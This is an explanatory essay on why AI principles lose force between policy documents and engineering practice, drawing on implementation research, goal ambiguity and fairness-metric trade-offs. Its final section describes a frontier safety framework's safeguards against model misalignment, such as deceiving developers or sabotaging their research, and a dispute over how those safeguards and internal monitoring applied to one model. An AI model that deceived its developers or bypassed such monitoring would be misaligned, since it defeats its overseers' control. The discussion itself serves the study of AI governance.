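# How AI principles lose their force between policy documents and engineering practice

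## What are AI principles, and how do they reach the people who build systems?

AI principles are general statements of the values that artificial intelligence systems, or the organisations that make them, should respect, such as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many of them since 2016. Google's 2018 set included "Be socially beneficial" and "Be accountable to people". An engineer cannot work out what to build from statements like these. Different people handle the several documents and decisions that come between a principle and the finished product, and the product may not follow the principle.

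Researchers call this the principles-to-practices gap, and it affects the public as well as the companies' customers. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, pointed out that company declarations of principle give policymakers a reason to hold off on new regulation. If the declarations change little in the product, the public is left without the regulation or what the companies offered instead.

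### From a sentence to a launch

People in the field often use "principle", "commitment" and "policy" interchangeably, though the three differ in how much they specify and whom they bind. In a hypothetical example, a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and its chief executive announces that the tool will be fair.

| Stage | The hiring tool | Who mostly handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: a general statement of what to respect | "Our hiring tool will be fair." | Executives |
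| Commitment: a published promise to do or refrain from something specific | "Before every major release we will test the tool for differences between men and women." | Policy and legal staff |
| Internal policy: a rule for employees | Every product that ranks people needs a fairness review before launch; a vice-president may grant exceptions. | Responsible AI or safety team, with legal staff |
| Technical requirement: a property the software must have | The tool must shortlist qualified women at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men. | Product managers and engineers |
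| Test: a measurement against the requirement | A trial run on 400 past applications | Engineers and data annotators |
| Release decision | Launch, delay, or launch under an exception | A senior manager or launch committee |

A responsible AI team consists of employees whose job is to apply ethics, fairness or safety principles to their company's products. Data annotators, who often work outside the company, label the examples that engineers use to train and test a system.

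Real companies differ in how many of these stages they fill in. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, noted that the software company SAP proposed an ethics steering committee and an advisory panel, and that IBM gave its staff recommended actions and questions. The Finnish firm Futurice promised to "avoid creating or reinforcing bias" but didn't clearly explain what would change. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of American state governments, suggest asking which later document has to enforce a commitment, and the question applies equally well to companies. At the hiring company, the promise to test depends on the internal policy, and the policy has little effect if the vice-president grants every exception.

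The trial run shows how much the result depends on the middle stages. Suppose the 400 applications come from 200 men and 200 women, and the annotators have marked 100 of the men and 50 of the women as qualified. The tool shortlists 60 of the qualified men, 27 of the qualified women and nobody else. The shortlisting rates for qualified applicants are therefore 60% for men and 54% for women. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, so the tool passes. If the engineers had written the requirement for all applicants instead of qualified ones, the rates would have been 30% and 13.5%. The women's rate would then have been only 45% of the men's, and the same tool would have failed. Neither version is an obvious misreading of "fair". The pass also depends on the annotators' judgments of who was qualified, and this test cannot detect whether they underrated women.

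*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), describes responsible AI as a matter of practitioners' daily choices and trade-offs as well as principles.

Product managers work between leadership and engineers, setting priorities and allocating resources, and their colleagues tend to see them as the people who decide. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. The managers, however, mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set from above, without independent authority over ethical questions. So an engineer may leave a doubt about fairness to a product manager who thinks someone higher up should handle it. A release gate, a required check before launch, avoids this only if a particular person has the authority to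 stop the product and knows they have it.

### How the documents multiplied

The first wave of AI principles came between 2016 and 2019. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The documents had already converged on a shared vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice or fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

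The agreement was mostly about wording. Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to carry them out. Few documents defined responsibility, and they differed over whether it belonged to developers, designers, institutions or the industry. Some of the recommended measures also conflicted. For instance, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people control over their own data. The documents covered means of enforcement less often than values. In a smaller comparison, Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, counted 17 guidelines that covered fairness and 17 that covered privacy, but only four that covered certification of AI products. The hiring company could have endorsed every popular principle of 2019 without settling any of the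 choices in the table.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, attention moved to general-purpose models and the promises became more specific. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for severe risks.

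Two kinds of document became customary alongside these promises. A model card is a short document describing a trained model's intended uses, measured performance (ideally for different groups of people) and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in a 2019 paper. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and reports the tests that the developer ran before release. System cards for leading models can exceed a hundred pages. Both kinds of card belong to the testing stage because they record results, and a company can publish either without committing to any particular result.

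A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards it must have in place when a model reaches a danger threshold. If tests indicate that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the framework might require tighter security and stronger filters before release. On paper, this puts the commitment, internal policy, requirement, test and release decision in one document, though frameworks vary in how much of this they contain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count of twelve published policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management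 now in use by AI developers, but adds that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies comply.

Since 2025, legislators have begun to turn the voluntary documents into legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's think-tank study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). From January 1, 2027, New York's law requires frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to create, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Each company still writes its own framework, but failing to follow it becomes a breach of law.

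The European Union's AI Act has put duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that it is unclear what that means in practice. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail for this general requirement. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

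### Two early diagnoses

By 2019 the most popular AI principles closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The resemblance gave them some credibility, but Mittelstadt argued that it should not have, because principles work in medicine as a result of supporting conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers in private firms have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies owe their fiduciary duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to specific new rules, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared understanding of good conduct. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents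 and institutional policies to help them apply principles to particular cases. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a computing society can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working.

Mittelstadt argues that turning a principle into a norm, and the norm into a requirement, takes a value judgement at each step, so people can agree on the principle without agreeing on the requirement. Everyone may agree that the hiring tool should be fair, for example, but that does not mean anyone has agreed to the 90% requirement.

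The argument's best evidence concerns sanctions. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. The comparison with medicine is weaker. If medicine acquired many of its rules after disasters, AI development may be at an early stage of the same process. The legal gap has also narrowed since 2019, but only for some companies. DWT puts New York's fines at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the law concerns catastrophic risk and does not cover a company that merely builds a hiring tool on someone else's model.

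Where Mittelstadt compared professions, Schiff and colleagues looked mainly at how the work gets done, and they offered five overlapping explanations of the gap:

- AI affects people in more ways than engineers usually consider. Engineers tend to think about the physical harm one product may cause, while many harms come from several systems acting together over time.
- Responsibility spreads across many hands. Engineers answer for the quality of the product and managers for revenue, and the ethicists who might answer for the rest often only advise.
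- The disciplines talk past each other. An engineer picks a fairness metric that a social scientist finds far too narrow, and the social scientist proposes reforms that no engineer could build.
- There are too many tools. An earlier review had found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, many of them with little practical guidance.
- Companies separate technical staff from the staff who consider wider consequences. The second group may then ban a system that a modification would have fixed, or approve one whose risks they do not understand.

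Schiff and colleagues call these candidate explanations and did not measure how much each contributes. Some critics held that companies publish principles to protect their reputations and deflect scrutiny from business decisions. Schiff and colleagues allowed that this may be true of some firms, but they preferred to see a company as a set of coalitions with competing aims. If they are right, even a sincere principle can fail completely, so the failure alone is poor evidence of bad faith.

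### What it means for a principle to lose force

A principle's force is how much it changes what a company builds or releases. It can lose that force when its content changes, when the company gives it lower priority, or when paperwork replaces the result it calls for.

Some change in a principle's content is unavoidable, because nobody can test for "fair" until someone has narrowed its meaning. Something is lost when the narrower version omits what an ordinary reader would take the principle to promise. The hiring company's commitment covers men and women but leaves out age and disability, so a tool that pushes older applicants far down the rankings could pass every later stage. An outsider with access to the documents can often find such omissions by comparing them.

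A principle can lose priority while every document stays the same. Suppose the tool misses the 90% requirement a week before an important customer expects delivery, and the vice-president grants an exception. The delivery date has then taken priority over the principle. Mittelstadt warned that firms may discard ethical considerations when these conflict with commercial incentives. The evidence is in schedules, budgets and lists of exceptions, which companies seldom publish.

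Paperwork replaces the result when the company follows the procedure but the product stays as it would have been anyway. The responsible AI team holds its review, the product manager completes the form, the company publishes a model card, and nobody changes the tool or seriously considers holding it back. Mittelstadt cites research in which professionals often followed codes in letter rather than spirit, or used them as checklists. This loss is the hardest to see from outside, because a company where the review changed nothing can have the same completed forms as one where it changed a great deal. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what the engineers did differently because of the review.

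## Why do policies change on their way to the people who carry them out?

Governments had this problem long before AI companies did. In the mid-1960s the United States started a large set of antipoverty programmes, many of which achieved much less than their sponsors had promised. Political scientists began to study what happened between passing a law and delivering a service, and their work became known as implementation research. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) describes an earlier generation of scholars who assumed that officials would automatically carry out a policy once someone with authority had announced it.

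When a programme failed, people who made that assumption could only blame the plan or the planners. In *The Policy Implementation Process*, Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) thought this blame was often unjustified. They separated a policy (what officials formally announce) from its performance (what people actually receive) and its impact (what happens to the original problem). At the hiring company, the promise to test for differences between men and women is the policy. The tests that engineers run are the performance, and any improvement in qualified women's chances is the impact. Implementation has failed if the engineers never run the tests, but if they run every test and women's chances stay the same, the company may have implemented a badly conceived promise well.

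### The jobs programme in Oakland

The field's best-known case is a programme that hardly anyone opposed. The Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, wanted to create permanent jobs for minority residents of Oakland, California. It planned to pay for public works, including an airport hangar, a marine terminal and an access road to the city's new coliseum. A private company would then lease some of the facilities, expand and hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the money was available and local leaders supported the programme, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

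In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) attributed such changes to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". They traced 30 decision points at which the programme they studied could not continue without an agreement. Several parties often had to agree at the same point, so the programme needed 70 clearances, each an agreement from one party. The parties also had to keep to each agreement after making it.

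A party can favour a project and still delay it, because its staff may be busy with something else or its lawyers may want the contract in another form. A survey of the parties beforehand would not reveal this, since the party doesn't oppose the project. In the same way, the hiring company's lawyers, engineers and product managers could all sincerely want a fair tool, and the fairness test could still wait for months.

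O'Toole calls the book's story gripping but notes that its theory was fitted to the Oakland case afterwards, which limits what the case can prove. One programme that went badly can show that agreement on a goal does not guarantee results, but it can't show how often clearances cause programmes to fail.

### The arithmetic of clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky used their count to calculate the programme's chance of success. If each party agrees with probability *p*, whatever the others do, and a single refusal ends the programme, the chance of getting all 70 agreements is *p*⁷⁰. That chance is about 49% if each party is 99% likely to agree, about 3% at 95%, and about 0.06% at 90%. This is why the book's subtitle says in part that "it's amazing that federal programs work at all".

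But many federal programmes do work, so the calculation must be flawed. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that refusals are rarely final and that clearances are linked. Hill and Hupe (2025) explain in *Implementing Public Policy* that, on Bowen's account, the parties usually deal with one another repeatedly and on several matters at once, which makes cooperation much more likely than a string of one-off decisions would suggest.

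The table below shows how much two of the tactics Bowen considered, persistence and packaging, could help in a programme like Oakland's. With persistence, the programme's backers ask each party up to three times. With packaging, they combine the 70 clearances into 10 bundles and get one decision per bundle.

| Chance of agreement at each request | 70 clearances, one try each | 70 clearances, up to three tries each | 10 bundles, one try each |
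|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | over 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 3% | 99% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 93% | 35% |

In the bottom row, each party agrees 90% of the time, so the probability that it refuses three times running is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Each clearance therefore succeeds with a probability of 0.999. Allowing three tries raises the programme's chance of getting all 70 clearances from almost zero to 0.999⁷⁰, or about 93%.

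The original calculation treats the 70 answers as independent, so that one party's answer gives no information about the next, but real answers tend to be correlated. If all 70 parties always answered alike, the programme's chance at *p* = 0.90 would be 90%. Bowen also discussed bandwagons, where early agreements make later ones more likely. If the first ten parties each agree with a probability of 0.90, and their example raises the probability to 0.999 for each of the other 60, the programme's chance is about 33%. One agreement can also make another less likely, as when backers win over the finance department by cutting the budget and lose the department that needed the money.

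Bowen's tactic of trying three times helps this much only if each attempt is independent of the last. That assumption is reasonable when an official refused because a form was incomplete, but much less so when the official's agency stands to lose from the project. For the packaging figure, Bowen assumes that a bundle of seven clearances is as easy to pass as a single one. If the seven parties in each bundle still decide separately, its chance of passing is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and packaging gains nothing. Packaging helps when the parties can trade, each accepting something it dislikes in return for something it wants.

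Bowen's list of tactics also includes policy reduction, or dropping parts of a programme so that it needs fewer agreements. At *p* = 0.95, cutting the clearances from 70 to 35 raises the chance of success from 3% to about 17%. But for a principle such as fairness, the dropped parts may be the ones that matter. The hiring company's test is more likely to take place if it covers only men and women and leaves out age, because data on age would need another department's approval.

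Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, was harsher about the whole approach, concluding that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The 0.06% should therefore not be read as an estimate of how federal programmes fare. The model still supports a more modest point, that small risks accumulate quickly when a policy needs many separate agreements. Delays accumulate too. If each of 70 clearances takes three weeks and they come one after another, the programme needs 210 weeks, or about four years, even when every party agrees. Asking again after refusals makes a programme more likely to happen, but would add about 23 weeks at *p* = 0.90.

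The same arithmetic applies to a promise inside a company. Suppose the hiring company's fairness test involves 12 hand-offs, from the lawyers who permit the use of data on applicants' sex to the vice-president who reads the result before approving the launch. Suppose also that each hand-off has a 95% chance of going as the promise requires, independently of the others. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that the full test takes place and its result reaches the vice-president is then 0.95¹², or about 54%. If someone checks every hand-off and catches half of the failures, the chance rises to about 74%.

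In Oakland, a missing agreement left an empty site that anyone could see, but the hiring company can launch its tool even when an agreement is missing. An engineer runs the test on whatever data is available, the vice-president gets a summary without separate figures for men and women, and nobody has refused anything. Persistence doesn't help if nobody notices the failure. A release gate changes the default so that a missing test holds up the launch, provided that the person in charge of the gate is willing to use it.

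### Top-down and bottom-up

The Oakland study measured a programme against the federal government's goals for it, an approach researchers call the top-down view. Van Meter and Van Horn defined implementation in these terms, as actions aimed at objectives set by an earlier policy decision. On this view, a policy fails to the extent that the people carrying it out fall short of those objectives.

Van Meter and Van Horn linked a policy's performance to six groups of factors. Three concern the policy and its setting: how specific its standards are, what resources come with it, and the surrounding economic and political conditions. The other three concern the organisations involved: how they communicate and enforce the policy, what the implementing agency is like, and whether the people doing the work understand the policy, accept it and care about it. People distort messages as they pass them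 down, sometimes deliberately, and their superiors may not find out. Van Meter and Van Horn cite research by Herbert Kaufman showing that reports from below are often inadequate and that superiors often do not want to know what is happening there.

Within an organisation, superiors can correct changes to a policy by promoting, moving or dismissing people, or by cutting their budgets. They have fewer options across organisations, where they depend more on advice, persuasion and money. An AI company faces both situations because it employs its engineers but often hires its data annotators through another firm.

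Van Meter and Van Horn also proposed that implementation goes best when a policy requires little change and the participants agree on its goals, and that agreement matters more than the amount of change. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, American factories switched to making armaments and the government rationed scarce goods, enormous changes that most people thought necessary. If the hypothesis holds for companies, a small fairness check that product managers consider pointless should do worse than a large reorganisation they believe in. Oakland shows that agreement is not sufficient, and Van Meter and Van Horn warned that problems would remain even when everyone shared the goals.

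Other top-down writers concentrated on what policymakers could control. Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian, whose work Hill and Hupe summarise, asked four things about a policy:

- how far officials' actions matched the original decision;
- how far the policy achieved its objectives over time;
- which factors had mattered most;
- how policymakers had revised the policy in the light of experience.

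They sorted the causes of success and failure into the difficulty of the problem, political and other conditions outside the law, and the law's ability to structure what happens next. Their advice to policymakers was mostly about the law, because that was what policymakers could change. For the hiring company, this would mean stating the test, the person responsible and the budget in its promise.

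The British writers Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn listed the conditions for perfect implementation, including enough time and money, a correct theory of cause and effect, complete agreement on objectives, a single agency that depends on hardly anyone else, and perfect obedience. They knew that no real programme would meet them all. Alexander's paper suggests that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on each other, which casts doubt on whether the single-agency condition is desirable.

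Eugene Bardach, an American political scientist, thought a policy's sponsor had to stay involved after winning the vote. Bardach's model sponsor was Frank Lanterman, a California politician who devoted the last part of his career to one mental health reform, removing obstacles, influencing appointments and promoting further laws when needed. At the hiring company, the equivalent would be an executive who still asks about the fairness test a year after announcing it.

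Bottom-up researchers start from the people who do the work. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the daily decisions of frontline public employees, such as teachers and police officers, in effect become the policy. Richard Elmore proposed designing policy by working backwards from those decisions. The Swedish researcher Benny Hjern and colleagues studied European employment and training programmes by asking people whom they worked with, following up those contacts, and mapping the resulting network, which often crossed the formal boundaries between organisations. Hjern objected that Mazmanian and Sabatier were helping politicians control administrators, which does not necessarily make implementation effective.

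Susan Barrett and Colin Fudge, two British scholars, went further, arguing that if implementation means getting something done, then "performance rather than conformance" is the main objective and compromise is a way to achieve it. By this standard, those who carry out a policy can depart from its text without failing, as long as they get something useful done for the people it concerns.

The same conduct can be a failure by one standard and a success by the other. If an engineer at the hiring company discovers that the annotators have underrated women, and replaces the promised test with one based on how well people later performed in the job, a top-down researcher would record a departure from the commitment, while a bottom-up researcher might record an improvement. If the engineer instead switches tests because the new one is quicker and the tool is sure to pass it, the commitment has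 changed in the same way. A researcher can distinguish the two cases only with a view about what the test was for.

Hill and Hupe raise this difficulty against Barrett and Fudge. Without reference to somebody's goals, they ask, how can anyone tell a compromise that achieves something from one that throws an objective away? For published AI commitments the objection seems right, because customers and regulators rely on what the company said it would do. The top-down standard is hard to avoid when judging whether a company kept its promise. The bottom-up researchers are more useful for explaining why it didn't, since they look at the choices that engineers and managers actually face. (Hogwood and Gunn defended the top-down view on the ground that policymakers are democratically elected, which company executives are not.)

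Wildavsky also moved away from the original position. In a chapter for the second edition of the Oakland book, he and the scholar Giandomenico Majone described implementation as evolution, with policy and practice shaping each other.

### Ambiguity and conflict

Richard Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) proposed a way to resolve the debate. Matland argued that top-down researchers tended to study clear policies and bottom-up researchers tended to study uncertain ones, so each side's findings reflected the kind of policy it studied. Other reviewers had responded to the disagreement by compiling long lists of factors. Matland answered that the field already had some three hundred factors and now needed to organize them.

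Matland classifies implementation by a policy's ambiguity and conflict. A policy is ambiguous when its goals, or the ways to reach them, can be read differently. Conflict is how much the parties want incompatible things from the policy. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of implementation, and a different factor decides the outcome in each. The first four columns of the table follow Hill and Hupe's summary of Matland, and the AI commitments in the last column are illustrations.

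| Type | Ambiguity and conflict | What decides the outcome | Matland's example | An AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low ambiguity, low conflict | Resources | Smallpox eradication | Publish a model card with every release |
| Political | Low ambiguity, high conflict | Power | Busing pupils to desegregate schools | Withhold a model that crosses a stated danger threshold until safeguards are ready |
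| Experimental | High ambiguity, low conflict | Local conditions | Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children | Have insiders and outsiders test models before release |
| Symbolic | High ambiguity, high conflict | The strength of local coalitions | Community action agencies, local antipoverty bodies | Avoid creating or reinforcing bias |

Publishing a model card is close to an administrative task. Anyone can check whether the card exists, and few employees lose anything when it is published. If a card is missing, it is probably because nobody had time to collect and write up the results, and a company can fix that with more staff. This applies only to publishing the card, since a duty to report embarrassing results would meet more resistance.

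A promise to withhold a dangerous model can be just as clear and far more costly. If the threshold is precise, everyone can see when the model has crossed it, and the sales staff can also see how much revenue the company will lose by waiting. More staff or better guidance would not settle the dispute between those who want to wait and those who want to launch. The outcome depends on which side has more power. If the threshold is vague, those who want to launch can avoid the dispute by arguing that the model has not reached it, which puts the commitment in the symbolic row.

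The pre-release testing that seven companies promised the White House in 2023 fits the experimental type. Few people at an AI company object to testing in principle, but a general promise to test leaves open what the testers should look for, how long they get and how much access they have. The results depend on who does the testing and what tools they have, and two companies can keep the promise in very different ways. That variety is useful if they compare what they learned. Without a definite standard, though, testing can also become a lower priority while everyone continues to support it.

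Futurice's promise to avoid creating or reinforcing bias is ambiguous enough for the bottom row, but it belongs there only if the people involved disagree enough, as they would at many companies. People can fight over such a vague statement because "bias" matters to them before anyone has defined it, and each definition favours some applicants over others. In one product team, researchers and lawyers may together be strong enough to insist on a demanding test, while in another the managers responsible for sales may prevail and settle on a much weaker one. Both teams would be working from the same promise, and an outsider would struggle to say which had broken it.

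Sabatier later judged that implementation theory had "essentially ground to a halt" in the late 1980s and that attempts to revive it, including Matland's, had not succeeded. Sabatier was hardly neutral, having been a leading figure in the debate Matland was trying to settle. Still, the four types are more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a tested theory. In one case that means looking at budgets, and in another at who can overrule whom.

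Hill and Hupe raise a more practical doubt about how easily anyone can put a policy in the right box, and they note that ambiguity and conflict affect each other. At the hiring company, everyone could support a fair tool while "fair" had no definite meaning. Once someone proposed the 90% requirement, the sales manager could work out that the current version might fail, so making the promise clearer brought the conflict into the open. Leaving the number out would have delayed the conflict, but an engineer would still have had to choose a number to build the test.

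## What happens when a principle is too vague to build from?

An engineer who has to choose a number because "fair" does not specify one faces what public administration scholars call goal ambiguity. People have long complained about vague government goals, but few researchers had measured the vagueness before Chun and Rainey did so in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies* (2005). They defined goal ambiguity as the extent to which a goal "allows leeway for interpretation" and distinguished four kinds.

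| Kind of ambiguity | What people can read differently | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension | What the overall purpose means | "Be socially beneficial" could refer to a product's users or to everyone it affects. |
| Directive | Which actions the goal calls for | "Our hiring tool will be fair" could mean hiding applicants' sex from the model, collecting more data or changing the cut-off score. |
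| Evaluative | What counts as success | A developer promises to make a risk acceptably small and gives no acceptable level. |
| Priority | Which goal comes first | A chatbot should help users and avoid harm, and a user asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. |

*The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee, 2006) describes how three kinds of ambiguity were measured from official documents. The measure of directive ambiguity was the length of an agency's regulations relative to the statutes behind them, since a vague law needs more rules to explain it. Evaluative ambiguity was the share of an agency's performance indicators that were subjective or that counted work done instead of results. Priority ambiguity was based on the number of long-term goals and annual targets. The evaluative measure agreed fairly well with clarity grades that a government watchdog had given 24 agencies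 (a correlation of 0.52). The length comparison is cruder. Its correlation with another measure of vague directions was only 0.29, and some agencies may need long regulations because their subject is technical.

Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, compared the ambiguity of agencies' goals with federal employees' answers to a 2000 survey. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity did worse on all four measures of performance (managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality). Priority ambiguity was associated with lower managerial effectiveness. They do not list mission ambiguity among the significant links.

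The vagueness was measured from documents and the performance ratings came from employees, so a disgruntled workforce could not have produced both halves of the result. The cause is less clear, because an agency whose work is hard to measure may have vague goals and modest ratings for that same reason. *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* (Jung, 2014) also notes that researchers had rarely tested the link for individual programmes, which resemble a single AI product more than a whole agency does. Still, if the pattern carries over to companies, a lofty mission does little harm as long as somebody adds directions and a test.

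Lee's analysis of 115 agencies found that those with more attention from Congress, the president and the media had vaguer evaluation standards and priorities. Public scrutiny of AI companies might therefore encourage vaguer promises, although vague standards and priorities may also attract more attention.

### Who decides what "fair" means?

Agreeing to measure fairness with numbers does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 job applicants each, with 500 qualified people in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, 80% of the people the model accepts are qualified (its precision), and it accepts 80% of the qualified people (its recall).

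| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people accepted | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified applicant from the first group is four times as likely to get through as one from the second. Nobody has to design that difference into the model. It follows from an identity in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

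FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group that is qualified, and PPV is precision. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified people the model rejects, so 1 − FNR is recall. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people it accepts.

The identity follows from counting. The qualified people whom the model accepts make up *p* × recall of the whole group. Precision determines how many unqualified people the model accepts along with them. At 80% precision, it accepts one for every four qualified people. Dividing these unqualified people's share of the group by the share of everyone unqualified, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. This is (0.5/0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the first group and (0.2/0.8) × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the second.

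The company could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up some recall or precision. To lower the first group's rate to 5% at the same precision, the model could accept only 100 of the 500 qualified people, and recall would fall to 20%. To raise the second group's rate to 20% at the same recall, it would accept 160 unqualified people alongside the 160 qualified ones, and precision would fall to 50%.

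A well-known dispute of this kind was over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) describes the news organisation ProPublica's finding that the score wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to produce unequal error rates of some kind. A false positive may keep a defendant in jail, but in hiring it gives an unqualified applicant an interview, so the same metric can measure a harm in one product and a benefit in another.

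Equal false positive rates are also a contested goal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the rate is a poor guide to a group's well-being because it depends heavily on the makeup of the group. In the hiring example, suppose 1,500 more unqualified people from the first group apply and the model rejects them all. The group's false positive rate falls from 20% to 5% (100 out of 2,000), matching the second group's, even though the model treats every earlier applicant the same as before.

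Setting different cut-off scores for different groups can equalise their error rates, but it can create other disparities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which a model predicts a trait that 50% of one group and 30% of another have. With a single cut-off of 0.50, the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raised its false positive rate to 26.9% and also brought the two groups' false negative rates close together. But by Chouldechova's identity, only about 54% of the people then selected from the second group would be correct selections, compared with 73% in the first. Two people from different groups with the same score could also get different decisions.

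The conflict disappears if both groups have the same share of qualified people or if the model never makes a mistake, but a company can't count on either. So whoever picks the metric decides what "fair" means. A lawyer worried about discrimination claims might compare overall acceptance rates, and a sales manager might prefer precision because customers notice unqualified candidates.

### Picking from the toolkit

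Practitioners often have to make such choices with little help. In more than 100 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported that policies, guidelines or tools for responsible AI were too abstract for daily work. One survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to apply guidelines from large technology firms, largely because these did not correspond to particular stages of development. Most of the studies in the review relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, so the count does not measure how many companies have the problem. But the complaint appears in the earliest studies, from 2019, and in those from 2025, after many companies had adopted more of these tools.

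Fairness toolkits are software packages that offer ready-made metrics for applying a vague principle, but interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found that people who wanted to use them often did not understand how the metrics differed. Some could not distinguish disparate impact, which compares acceptance rates, from equal opportunity, which compares recall. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues summarise, many practitioners applied every metric a toolkit offered without knowing what each meant or whether it suited the product. They then used the metrics they had picked to justify calling the model fair.

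For the hiring model above, that approach would yield a perfect match between the groups on precision and recall and large gaps on the other two metrics. A team in a hurry could report the first pair, and every number in the report would be true. (Some teams do better: several studies since 2023 describe established procedures for fairness testing.)

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Frontier safety frameworks are much more specific than "be fair", yet a dispute in February 2026 depended on how to read one row of a table.

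OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas, including cybersecurity. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. For heavy use of such a model inside OpenAI, the framework lists the safeguard "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment here covers deceiving the model's developers, sabotaging their research or otherwise working against what they intended.

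The neighbouring column includes a condition about autonomy that the entry itself lacks. OpenAI explains there that models able to bypass its technical restrictions could compromise its control of other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Elsewhere, the framework defines this capability as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

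On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* announced that the company was treating its new programming model as High in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch. OpenAI did not claim to have met the misalignment standard. It monitored internal use of the model, but not in real time, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. Instead, a note in the system card said, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

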